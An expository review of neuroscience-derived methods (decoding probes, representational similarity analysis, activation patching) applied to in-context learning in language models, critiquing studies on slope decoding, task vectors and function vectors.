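# Neuroscience methods for studying how language models represent tasks during in-context learning

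## In-context learning and the methods borrowed from neuroscience

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task that it infers from its prompt, without any change to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Tom Brown and colleagues brought this ability to wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, which could perform a broad range of tasks from a few examples in its prompt. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) traces later research on the subject to their work.

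A short prompt is enough to show it:

> Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →

A capable model continues with "Dirty", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. The two completed pairs are demonstrations, which makes this a 2-shot prompt, and "Clean" is the query, the input whose answer the model must supply. If the demonstrations were "Hot → Chaud, Big → Grand", the same query would call for the French word "Propre". The query and the weights are the same in both cases, so the difference in the answer must come from something the model computed from the demonstrations.

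Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brains and have developed methods for inferring from recorded activity what a person or animal is seeing or doing. The internal activity of a language model is also a large set of numbers that varies with the input, so researchers can use these methods with little change, though they also face the same disputes about what the results mean.

### What there is to record

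A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position. Almost all current models are transformers, networks that process every position through a stack of layers. At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write the update at the last token as

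> h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + MLP(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ,1) to a(ℓ,J) are the outputs of that layer's attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. MLP(ℓ) is the output of a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

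Each of these vectors is an activation, and a researcher can save any of them exactly. Brain researchers have less precise measurements. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a typical voxel in the primary visual cortex contains around 40,000 neurons.

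Position matters because information in these models flows only forwards, so the final arrow can draw on the whole prompt, but the first "Hot" cannot hold anything about the pairs after it. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concentrates on the last position, where the model predicts its answer. Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*, instead pool the activations of all the prompt's tokens into one vector, taking the maximum or average of each coordinate. A pooled vector is convenient for comparing whole prompts, but a task signal in it could come from anywhere in the prompt, including positions that don't influence the answer.

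### What counts as "the task"

Opiełka and colleagues treat a task as a relation between words, and they use seven: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Yousefi and colleagues use straight lines. One of their prompts gives the points (0.86, 22.2), (0.44, 13.8) and (0.63, 17.6) and asks for the missing coordinate of a point whose x is 0.49. The points lie on y = 20x + 5, so the right answer is 14.8. The researchers look in the activations for the line's slope, which is 20 here.

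In other experiments the task is a classification rule. The demonstrations pair inputs with labels, and the model must infer which property of the input determines the label. The task can also be a hidden context. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports a reversal-learning experiment with people and models in which the correct responses depend on which of two contexts is active. Context switches are unannounced, so participants learn from their first error after a switch that the old mapping no longer holds. A participant who has grasped the structure can then respond correctly to the other stimuli before seeing any of them in the new context.

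A result about one of these kinds of task may not hold for another. Antonyms appear many times in a model's training data, so an antonym signal in its activations may reflect stored knowledge that the prompt has called up. The model can get the slope of a particular line, or the current context, only from the prompt.

### Decoding

Decoding means training a simple classifier, or probe, to read a variable from recorded activity. *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Pietrini and colleagues, 2001) is an early and influential example. Researchers had mostly used fMRI to find which region responds most strongly to a category such as faces or houses. Haxby's group found that each category of object produced a distinct pattern of response across many voxels. They could still identify the category a person was viewing after leaving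 out the regions that responded most strongly to it. In his own account of how the method began, *Multivariate pattern analysis of fMRI* (2012), Haxby credits the 2001 paper with introducing what became known as multivariate pattern analysis.

His group's evidence came from correlations between patterns. Kamitani and Tong, whose work de-Wit and colleagues review, instead trained a linear classifier on activity in the primary visual cortex to decode the orientation of the lines a person was looking at. Each voxel had at most a slight bias towards one orientation, but the classifier added up these weak signals.

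*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) sets out the usual procedure. If a region has N voxels, each trial is a point in N-dimensional space. The researcher uses some of the trials to fit a boundary between the conditions, then checks how often the boundary assigns the remaining trials to the right condition. The researcher repeats this with different splits and averages the accuracy. Accuracy reliably above chance means that the patterns differ between conditions.

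For a language model, the coordinates of an activation take the place of voxels, and prompts take the place of trials. Yousefi and colleagues train a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to identify which of eight slopes the line in a prompt has. If the slopes are equally common, random guessing would be right one time in eight. Testing the classifier on prompts it did not see in training matters because an activation has so many coordinates that a classifier can fit almost any labelling of a small set of prompts.

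### Representational similarity analysis

Decoding gives one number for one variable. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addresses a different problem, which is how to compare brain recordings with computational models, behaviour, or recordings from another species when their units do not line up. For example, researchers do not know in advance which voxel corresponds to which unit of a network. For each system, the researcher computes how dissimilar the responses to every pair of stimuli are, puts the values in a matrix, and then compares the matrices instead of the activity patterns. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) explains that this removes the need for a mapping between the units, because each matrix has one row per stimulus regardless of the system. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield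 and colleagues, 2014) describes the matrix as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

In studies of in-context learning, the second matrix usually comes from a hypothesis instead of another recording. The calculation has four steps, which can be done by hand for an invented example with four prompts. Prompts A1 and A2 use different words to demonstrate antonyms, and T1 and T2 demonstrate translation.

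First, the researcher runs the prompts through the model and saves one activation for each, from the same layer and component. Second, she computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. (Brain researchers tend to work with dissimilarities, which reverses the scale and changes nothing else of importance here.) Third, she writes down a hypothesis matrix, with 1 for pairs of prompts that share a task and 0 for pairs that do not. Last, she correlates the two matrices. Both are symmetric and have uninformative diagonals, since every prompt is perfectly similar to itself, so only the entries below the diagonal count. Four prompts give six of them:

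| Pair | Cosine similarity | Its rank | Hypothesis | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| T1, T2 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A1, T1 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A1, T2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A2, T1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A2, T2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

Opiełka and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. Tied entries share the average of the ranks they occupy, which is why 5.5 and 2.5 appear. Both columns of ranks have a mean of 3.5. The products of the paired deviations from that mean add up to 12, and the squared deviations add up to 17.5 for the similarities and 12 for the hypothesis. The correlation is 12 / √(17.5 × 12), or about 0.83.

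This is the highest score that six distinct similarities can reach, because both same-task pairs rank above all the others. A higher score would require ties among the similarities, like those in the hypothesis. If the similarity of T1 and T2 dropped from 0.8 to 0.55, just below the most similar pair from different tasks, the score would fall to 0.62. The highest possible score also depends on the design. Opiełka and colleagues use 1,050 prompts, 150 for each of seven relations, so about 14% of all pairs share a relation and the highest possible score is roughly 0.60. Scores from experiments with different numbers of tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

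Ranks also discard the size of the differences between similarities. The example would still score 0.83 if the four between-task similarities were 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76, although the two tasks would then be barely separated. A high Spearman score means that pairs of prompts from the same task are reliably more similar than pairs from different tasks, but it doesn't measure how much more similar.

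The same activations can be scored against several hypotheses. Opiełka and colleagues use one matrix for the relation and another for the format of the question, open-ended or multiple-choice. In a good design, the hypotheses predict visibly different matrices, as in one experiment from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). Each prompt contains two pairs of items followed by the first item of one pair, and each problem has two versions, with the order of the pairs swapped. The final token is the same in both versions, but its pair is in a different slot. An attention head that represents the slot should produce two blocks of high similarity, one per slot. A head that represents the token should produce high similarity between the two versions of each problem, which appears as a diagonal line linking the blocks. With 20 problems, the heads that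 the paper assigns to a first stage of processing produced two strong blocks, and those assigned to a second stage produced both blocks and a diagonal. Without such a control, a high score can be hard to interpret, because prompts for the same task often share words too.

RSA and decoding can disagree about the same activations. A classifier may find one direction, among thousands, along which the tasks differ. RSA compares activations by cosine similarity, which depends on the whole vector, so it can miss a difference confined to that direction even if a later layer of the model could easily detect it. Yousefi and colleagues use both methods, and value RSA because it has no parameters to fit and so cannot overfit a data set.

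### Present, organised, used

Researchers use decoding and RSA to observe a model's activations, and activation patching to change them, much as neuroscientists stimulate a brain area. In activation patching, they take an activation from one run of the model and put it into another. Because they change nothing else directly in the second run, any change in the output is an effect of that activation.

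Researchers use these methods to support claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that an activation contains information about the task. Above-chance decoding on new prompts establishes this, but the claim is modest because the demonstrations in the input already carry that information. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* notes that a powerful enough decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, but this would not show that the retina's main purpose is to classify images. Decoding is more informative when the classifier is simple and the location is specific. If a linear probe can decode the task at the final arrow but fails at the same position a few layers earlier, the layers in between have made the task linearly readable there.

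A stronger claim is that the information is organised in a certain way. Activations for antonym prompts might lie close together whatever words the prompts contain, or two hidden contexts might differ along the same direction for every stimulus. Researchers can test such claims with RSA or with measures of population geometry, which describe how the activations for many inputs lie relative to one another. *Emergent Structured Representations*, for example, measures the overlap between the subspaces (the sets of directions) that activations occupy in different contexts. Such organisation can make some later computations easier, but it does not show that the model performs them.

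To explain a mechanism, the most important claim to establish is that the model uses the information. De-Wit and colleagues discuss this problem for brains in terms of a receiver. In a thermostat, the current in the wire carries information about temperature because the heater responds to it. If the heater responded only to the timing of pulses, an engineer who measured the strength of the current might find a strong correlation with temperature and still misunderstand how the device works. They argue that most neuroimaging treats the experimenter as the receiver, when it needs to explain how the rest of the cortex uses the signal. Ritchie and colleagues likewise reserve the word "representation" for an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

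In a language model, the receiver is whatever comes later in the computation, and patching tests it directly. Opiełka and colleagues corrupt the antonym prompt so that it reads "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →". The example pairs are no longer antonyms, so the model has little reason to answer "Dirty". The researchers then insert the output of a single attention head, averaged over intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of "Dirty" rises. A rise is evidence that later layers can use the head's output. It does not quite show that the model depends on that head in an ordinary run, where other heads may supply the same thing. To test that, researchers have to remove the activation and see whether the answer gets worse. Later studies' evidence for task vectors and function vectors, activations that carry a task from one prompt into another, comes from inserting activations.

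### The candidate mechanisms

According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), the mechanisms of in-context learning are not fully understood. Four proposed explanations recur, and some are compatible with one another.

One explanation is retrieval, in which the model already knows the task from training and the demonstrations only help it pick the right one. If so, there should be a compact activation that is much the same for all antonym prompts, for example, and transferring it to another prompt should make the model perform the task there. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) notes that nobody has yet found the circuit that would do this in a large language model. It identifies one in small transformers, the task recognition head, which encodes the context, pools it and decodes the result. In these small models, the same circuit could sometimes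 generalise to tasks absent from training, but under much tighter constraints than the competing mechanism.

The Bayesian account treats the demonstrations as evidence about which task is in force. The model's answer y to a query x, given demonstrations D, averages over the tasks t it considers possible:

> p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, t) p(t | D), summed over t

Suppose that antonyms and translation start out equally likely and that each demonstration is four times as probable under antonyms as under translation. One demonstration raises the probability of antonyms to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. An activation that tracked this probability should shift gradually as demonstrations accumulate. The account describes what the model computes but not which parts compute it, so retrieval could be one way to carry out the computation, with each task's vector weighted by that task's probability.

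Gradient descent trains a model by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce the error. On the third proposal, the model imitates this procedure within a single run, on a small inner model that exists only in its activations. In linear regression, for example, the inner model predicts w · x, with w starting at zero. One step of size η on half the summed squared error over the demonstrations gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the query is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). This is a sum of the demonstrated answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query, and a simplified attention head can compute it. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof by Ahn and colleagues that a transformer trained to its optimum on such problems performs one step of a rescaled form of gradient descent, and that with more attention layers, each layer can perform a step. Yousefi and colleagues object that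 this work, like the formal work on the Bayesian account, relies mostly on toy models and synthetic data. Their own line task would not distinguish the two accounts, because a model that fits a line by either method has to arrive at something like the slope.

The last candidate is copying by induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) summarises the case for them. Elhage and colleagues identified the heads in 2021, and a year later Olsson and colleagues argued that they are the main source of in-context learning, because they appear during training just when the ability improves sharply. Timing alone is weak evidence that the model uses these heads for in-context learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2025) provided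 stronger evidence by disabling the most prominent induction heads, which reduced performance on a range of language and pattern tasks. Literal copying cannot answer the antonym prompt, because "Clean" has no earlier occurrence and "Dirty" does not appear in the prompt at all. *Distinct mechanisms* describes a generalised version, the statistical induction head, which picks up how pairs of tokens go together in the context, but it would also have to get "Dirty" from outside the prompt.

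## Prompt similarity before and after adding examples

If examples in a prompt improve a model's answers, they must also change its activations. Yousefi and colleagues measured this change in two open models, Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B. They compared prompts with fewer and more examples, and checked whether the similarities between activations moved closer to a hypothesis matrix as the answers improved. They say they were the first to apply RSA to in-context learning at this scale. Both models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but later studies face the same difficulties with the method.

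### Fitting a line

For the line task, the researchers wrote 256 prompts using 16 lines with eight different slopes. Each prompt gives two to eight points before the query. In half of the prompts, the query's x-value lies within the range of the other points. In the other half, it is larger than all of them, so the model has to extrapolate.

After pooling the activations over the prompt, the researchers standardised the coordinates, because otherwise a few unusually large values can dominate the cosine similarity. Their hypothesis matrix groups prompts whose lines have the same slope. They trained the slope probe on the same pooled activations.

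With more points, both models' activations matched the hypothesis matrix better, and the probe identified the slope more accurately in every layer tested except the first. Llama-2's error also fell, most clearly when it extrapolated. Vicuna's error fell only when it interpolated. Overall, higher probe accuracy went with smaller errors, and the researchers conclude that examples lead a model to encode the slope better, which improves its answers.

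However, the pooled activations could contain more information about the slope simply because the prompt does. Two exact points determine a line. For example, the slope through (0.86, 22.2) and (0.44, 13.8) is 8.4 / 0.42, or 20. But the size of the y values is also a clue. If x lies between 0 and 1 and the intercept is 5, a slope of 20 gives y values from 5 to 25, while a slope of 2 gives values from 5 to 7. A single large y rules out the shallow line, and a prompt with eight points is more likely to contain one than a prompt with two. Since the researchers pooled over all the points, the pooled activations could reflect this clue even if the model never computed a slope.

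The result for the first layer is some evidence against this explanation. If the information came straight from the tokens, extra points should have helped the probe there too. So later layers must do something that makes the slope easier to read, but they may only be combining digits into numbers, which a model might do for any text with numbers. The researchers could have checked this by putting the same points in a prompt with a different question, such as how many points there are. If the slope were just as easy to decode from that prompt, the signal would have little to do with fitting a line.

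The probe may also have learned to recognise the 16 lines by their typical numbers and attach the right slope to each, without finding anything that parallel lines have in common. The researchers split the prompts into training and test sets at random, at least ten times, and do not mention keeping any line out of the training set. If they spread the prompts evenly, each line appears in 16 prompts and each slope belongs to two lines. Nearly every test prompt would then have had others from the same line in the training set. To rule this out, the researchers could have trained the probe on one line of each slope and tested it on the other.

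RSA has the same weakness here. In an even design, each prompt has 31 others with the same slope, and 15 of those come from the same line. Suppose the activations identified the line perfectly but contained no information about which lines are parallel, so that similarity was 1 for prompts from the same line and 0 otherwise. The correlation with the slope hypothesis would still be 0.67.

The correlation between probe accuracy and the model's error is also weak evidence that the model uses the slope. Probe accuracy is measured over a set of prompts, so the correlation has to compare sets, which differ in how many points their prompts contain. Extra points could help the probe and the model separately. Vicuna's results suggest that one can improve without the other, since its slope probe improved with more points but its extrapolations did not, even though extrapolation is where an accurate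 slope matters most. A better test would keep the points the same and vary only their order. In an appendix, the researchers find that Llama-2's error depends on this order, so they could have checked whether the orders that produce better answers also make the slope easier to decode.

### Reading past distractors

The second task is reading comprehension. In a typical prompt, Patricia is reading a book, Joseph is swimming, and Oliver, who is Joseph's neighbour, is doing the same thing as Patricia. The model has to answer what Oliver is doing. The researchers used ten names and ten activities, and put up to three sentences about people's activities in each prompt. When a prompt had two or three such sentences, adding one worked example improved both models' accuracy.

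For this task, the researchers pooled activations from only the question's tokens. This makes it a cleaner test than the line task, because those tokens are the same with and without the example, so any change in their activations must come from the example. The probe identified the correct activity more accurately after the researchers added an example, as long as the prompt contained distractors.

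The probe's accuracy is harder to interpret than its improvement after an example is added. In one sample prompt for Llama-2, the correct activity, watching TV, appears once and the distractor, riding a bike, appears twice, so a probe could tell them apart by counting mentions. The counts within the question can't easily explain the improvement, because they stay the same when the example is added.

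For RSA, the researchers used one hypothesis matrix for the name in the question and another for the activity in the correct answer. They averaged the two into a combined matrix, in which two prompts score 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. Adding one example significantly increased Vicuna's alignment with all three matrices and Llama-2's alignment with the activity and combined matrices. The researchers then tested the combined matrix at five depths in each model. The increase was significant in Vicuna's middle and deeper layers, but only at layer 60 in Llama-2.

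This result is weaker than the overall summary suggests. Five independent tests at a threshold of 0.01 would produce at least one false positive about 5% of the time. But the lack of significance in the other layers doesn't show that they contain no such information. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that in small networks trained to output two features of different difficulty, one feature accounted for more of the variation in the activations than the other. This skewed the similarity structure even though the networks computed both features. The activity in Llama-2 could likewise matter to its answer while having little effect on the similarity of whole vectors.

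The first version of the study had a third experiment, with personas such as a truthful or deceptive assistant, and its appendix gives the correlation values for the final layer. For prompts with no persona, one example raised the correlation with the activity matrix from 0.02 to 0.14 in Llama-2 and from 0.05 to 0.19 in Vicuna. With ten equally common activities, the Spearman correlation could be at most about 0.52. With a deceptive persona, Llama-2's correlation fell from 0.06 to 0.02.

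The largest increase was for the name matrix with the truthful persona, from about 0.04 to 0.56 in both models. Because the question contains the name, this matrix describes a word in the prompt more than anything the model has to infer. The 0.56 figure also needs checking, because it matches to four decimal places in both models (0.5584) and exceeds 0.52, the maximum possible with ten equally common names.

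More generally, the p-values wrongly treat the pairs as independent. In the persona experiment, a correlation of 0.0171 has a p-value of 0.0881, which implies about 10,000 observations. That would fit a full matrix for 100 prompts, in which every pair appears twice. *Beyond Language* (2026), a study of how language models represent the same concept in different formats, calls this kind of dependence a severe violation of the independence assumption. Each of N prompts appears in N − 1 pairs, so one unusual prompt can shift many entries together.

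*Beyond Language* uses a permutation test to account for the dependence between pairs that share a prompt. The researcher shuffles the prompt labels and rebuilds the hypothesis matrix many times to see how often chance produces a correlation as high as the real one. Each shuffle moves all of a prompt's pairs together, so the test does not treat them as independent. Yousefi and colleagues instead used Fisher's z-transformation to compare correlations before and after adding the example, and its standard form assumes independent observations. With 10,000 independent observations, an increase in correlation of less than 0.04 would be significant at the 0.01 level.

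It is also unclear how much the reading experiment can show about tasks, because every prompt in it has the same task, working out what someone is doing. Prompts that match in the activity matrix have the same answer. Better alignment could therefore mean that the model has singled out the relevant fact, or that it is already preparing the words of its reply, but neither is a representation of a task such as giving antonyms or translating.

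### Attention ratios

The researchers' other measure concerns where the model attends while it answers. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token, which determines how much it copies from there. Let r be the tokens of the model's response, s the tokens of the informative sentence, and p the tokens of the whole prompt. The attention ratio is

> ratio = [ (1/|s|) Σ A(i,j) ] / [ (1/|p|) Σ A(i,k) ]

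A(i,j) is the largest attention weight from token i to token j across the layer's heads. In both sums, i runs over the tokens in the response, while j runs over those in the informative sentence and k over those in the prompt. |s| and |p| are the numbers of tokens in the informative sentence and the prompt. A ratio above 1 means the response attends more to the average token in the informative sentence than to the average token in the prompt.

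Adding one example significantly raised the ratio in all five tested Vicuna layers and in all the Llama-2 layers except the last. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. Higher ratios were also associated with correct answers in both models.

The added example can raise this ratio without any change in how the model treats the question. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, and the five tokens of the informative sentence receive 30% of the attention. The ratio is (0.3 / 5) / (1 / 40), or 2.4. Now add a 40-token example that takes 20% of the attention, reducing the attention to every other token by a fifth. The informative sentence now receives 24%, and the ratio rises by 60% to (0.24 / 5) / (1 / 80), or 3.84. It rises even though the model attends less to the informative sentence and divides its attention between that sentence and the distractors in the same proportion as before.

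The first version of the study avoided this problem by dividing by attention to the distractors rather than attention to the whole prompt. That version covered only the last layer, where the increase was significant for Vicuna but not for Llama-2. Vicuna's result is therefore better evidence that the example shifts attention towards the relevant sentence.

Attention to the informative sentence could also correlate with correct answers because the model has already begun to write the right answer. A correct response repeats words from that sentence, such as "reading a book", which would cause induction heads to attend back to it. Measuring attention only at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins, would remove this ambiguity.

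### Confounds in the similarities

Yousefi and colleagues argue that RSA cannot overfit and avoids the spurious correlations that a trained probe can fit. But a confound is a property of the prompts that varies along with the property of interest, so RSA is as vulnerable to it as a probe is.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs from ten categories. They trained a second on the same photographs with a single coloured pixel added to each, at a location that depended on the category. They chose the ten locations so that the distances between them tracked the distances between categories in the first network's activations. The second network learned to use only the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and performing near chance without it.

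Although one network used the content of the photographs and the other used the pixel, the RSA score between them on images with the pixel was close to that between two normally trained networks. The score dropped sharply when the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them did not track the categories. Similarly, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a network trained on natural images did.

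This criticism applies most directly to comparisons between two complex systems. Dujmović and colleagues regard matrices built from explicit hypotheses as a good use of RSA, and Yousefi's group used this kind of matrix. A researcher knows what a hypothesis matrix contains, but she still has to show that the activations match it for the reason she has in mind.

In the invented example with two antonym prompts and two translation prompts, the similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with the task hypothesis. Suppose both antonym prompts were open-ended questions and both translation prompts were multiple-choice. A hypothesis matrix for format would then have a 1 for the same two pairs and a 0 for the other four, so its correlation would also be 0.83. The researcher could not tell from these correlations whether the activations reflect task or format.

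She can separate task from format by making A1 and T1 open-ended and A2 and T2 multiple-choice. The format matrix then has its 1s at A1–T1 and A2–T2. With the same similarities as before, the task hypothesis scores 0.83 and the format hypothesis −0.41, so the activations follow the task.

Several studies use rival matrices in this way. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) compares language models' activations with two matrices, one based on shared meaning and the other on the output label. *Beyond Language* uses separate matrices for the concept, the surface form, and structural properties such as the number of tokens. For the line task, useful rivals would have been matrices based on the identity of the line, the size of its y values, and the correct answer.

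When two hypotheses overlap only partly, a partial correlation can estimate what one explains beyond the other. If S is the measured similarity, T the task matrix and F the format matrix, then

> r(S,T | F) = [r(S,T) − r(S,F) r(T,F)] / √[(1 − r(S,F)²)(1 − r(T,F)²)]

In the redesigned example, r(T,F) is −0.5 and the partial correlation for the task is 0.79. In the original design, T and F were identical, so r(T,F) was 1, which made the denominator zero and the partial correlation undefined. Partial correlation can therefore adjust for a confound only if the researcher has identified it and the prompts allow the two properties to vary separately.

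*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) makes such an adjustment when testing whether models represent how concrete a word is, controlling for the word's frequency, length and spelling. The remaining partial correlation was 0.30 for fastText, an older method that gives each word one vector, and 0.22 for the larger of two BERT language models. It was only 0.06 for GPT-2.

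Input similarity is a confound in almost any experiment. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that even networks with random weights can look alike, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. Its similarity measure, which adjusts for this, was 0.43 for two random networks and 0.72 for a trained network and its fine-tuned version. For in-context learning, a researcher could make a similar adjustment using the token overlap between prompts, or run the same prompts through an untrained copy of the model as a baseline.

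Probes need comparable controls. *Beyond Language* trains its probe to identify concepts in one surface form and tests it on another, so the probe cannot succeed by learning the details of one format. For the line task, the equivalent control would be to train the probe on one line of each slope and test it on the other.

Even with these controls, the study could not have distinguished between the gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts, and Yousefi and colleagues consider their results consistent with both. To tell them apart, researchers would need a measurement whose expected result differs between the two accounts, such as whether successive layers contain the successive slope estimates that gradient descent would produce.

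The researchers also observed the activations without changing them. They chose RSA partly because it is easier to apply to very large models than causal interventions are, and they acknowledge that they did not isolate causal circuits.

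## Moving a task from one prompt to another

Two studies from 2023 used the kind of intervention that Yousefi and colleagues avoided. Both studies took an activation from a prompt with demonstrations and inserted it into a prompt without any. If the model then performs the task, the activation must have encoded the task, because nothing else in the new prompt indicates what to do with the query.

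### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model splits in-context learning into two stages. It would first compress the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and then apply θ to the query x without going back to the demonstrations. They write this as

> T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

T is the whole model, A is the part that compresses the demonstrations into θ, and f is the part that applies θ. In the simplest arrangement, a transformer's first L layers would build θ at the final arrow, and the remaining layers would use it.

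An ordinary run cannot separate A from f, because by layer L the residual stream at the final arrow already contains information from the query, and later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. The researchers used two runs to separate them. In the first, the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", with "Plum" as a dummy query, and they save the residual stream at the final arrow after layer L. In the second, the prompt is only "Corn →", and they overwrite the residual stream at the arrow after the same layer with the saved vector. The saved vector contains nothing about corn and the second prompt contains nothing about colours, so the model needs both to answer "Yellow".

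They chose L by trying each layer on a separate development set. In all seven models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer. The 18 tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and facts, and every answer was a single token. On average, the patched models kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy. Without the vector, accuracy on the same short prompts was only 10–20%.

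These averages cover a wide range, as some of the scores for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model show:

| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

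The list task is weak evidence for the vector, because the model mostly repeats the first item anyway. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it performs nearly as well as the few-shot prompt and better than a prompt with no demonstrations. Some of these vectors failed by that standard. For English-to-Spanish translation in the smallest Pythia model, the vector scored 0.26, compared with 0.76 for the few-shot prompt.

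The second run has no demonstrations, so it cannot show whether the later layers would use them if the prompt included them. To test this, Hendel and colleagues put the vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers therefore rely mainly on the state of the final arrow, at least when a researcher has replaced it. But replacing that state also erases its information about the demonstrated task. In an ordinary run, the arrow's state and the demonstrations indicate the same task, and the later layers could use both.

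The researchers also made 50 vectors for each task from different demonstrations and dummy queries, and found that vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. This result alone is open to the same objections as RSA, since the prompts about capitals all contain country names, which could make their vectors similar. But the transfer results make it likely that the clusters reflect something the model can use.

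### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token. They used the test described earlier, in which one head's average output from intact prompts replaces its output on a corrupted prompt such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →". The resulting change in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal indirect effect:

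> CIE = P(answer | corrupted prompt, a(ℓ,j) := ā(ℓ,j,t)) − P(answer | corrupted prompt)

Here ā(ℓ,j,t) is the average output of head j in layer ℓ on intact prompts for task t. If patching the head raises the probability of "Dirty" from 0.05 to 0.11, the effect is 0.06. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over the corrupted prompts for each task and then over the tasks:

> AIE(ℓ,j) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|Pₜ|) Σₚ CIE(ℓ,j | p)

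T is the set of tasks and Pₜ is the set of corrupted prompts for task t. Averaging over tasks favours heads that help a little with every task. With 40 tasks, a head that adds 0.2 to the probability in one task and nothing in the others has an AIE of 0.005, and ranks below a head that adds 0.01 in every task. Patching one head at a time also misses heads that have an effect only when patched together.

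The function vector for a task is the sum of the top heads' average outputs:

> v(t) = Σ ā(ℓ,j,t), summed over the heads with the highest AIE

The method uses the same attention heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers used 10 of the 448 heads. From the last token, these heads attend mostly to the outputs given in the demonstrations.

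Unlike Hendel's group, the researchers added their vector to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, about a third of the way through the layers. They tested six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English to French, and counted only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The scores are therefore shares of the model's few-shot successes:

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Corrupted demonstrations | With function vector |
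|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Scores are higher with corrupted demonstrations partly because those prompts still show the format and the kind of word to give. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it. However, accuracy varied considerably with the prompt's format.

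How researchers insert a vector greatly affects the result. Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average of the whole residual stream, which is close to Hendel's task vector, but in GPT-J this reached only 9.5% accuracy without demonstrations. Hendel's group overwrote the residual stream in the same model, at a layer they had tuned, and got 68% on antonyms and 72% on capitals. The test queries differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A transfer can therefore fail because researchers inserted the vector in the wrong way, even if the vector contains the task.

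Function vectors seem to do more than make a certain kind of word, such as names of capitals, more likely. The vector for plurals did give plural nouns when the researchers converted it directly into words. But when they replaced the original vectors with new ones that favoured the same top 100 words, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. Favouring the right words may therefore account for much of the effect for capitals, but little of it for antonyms. Function vectors also stopped working when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that the vectors start a computation that later layers must carry out.

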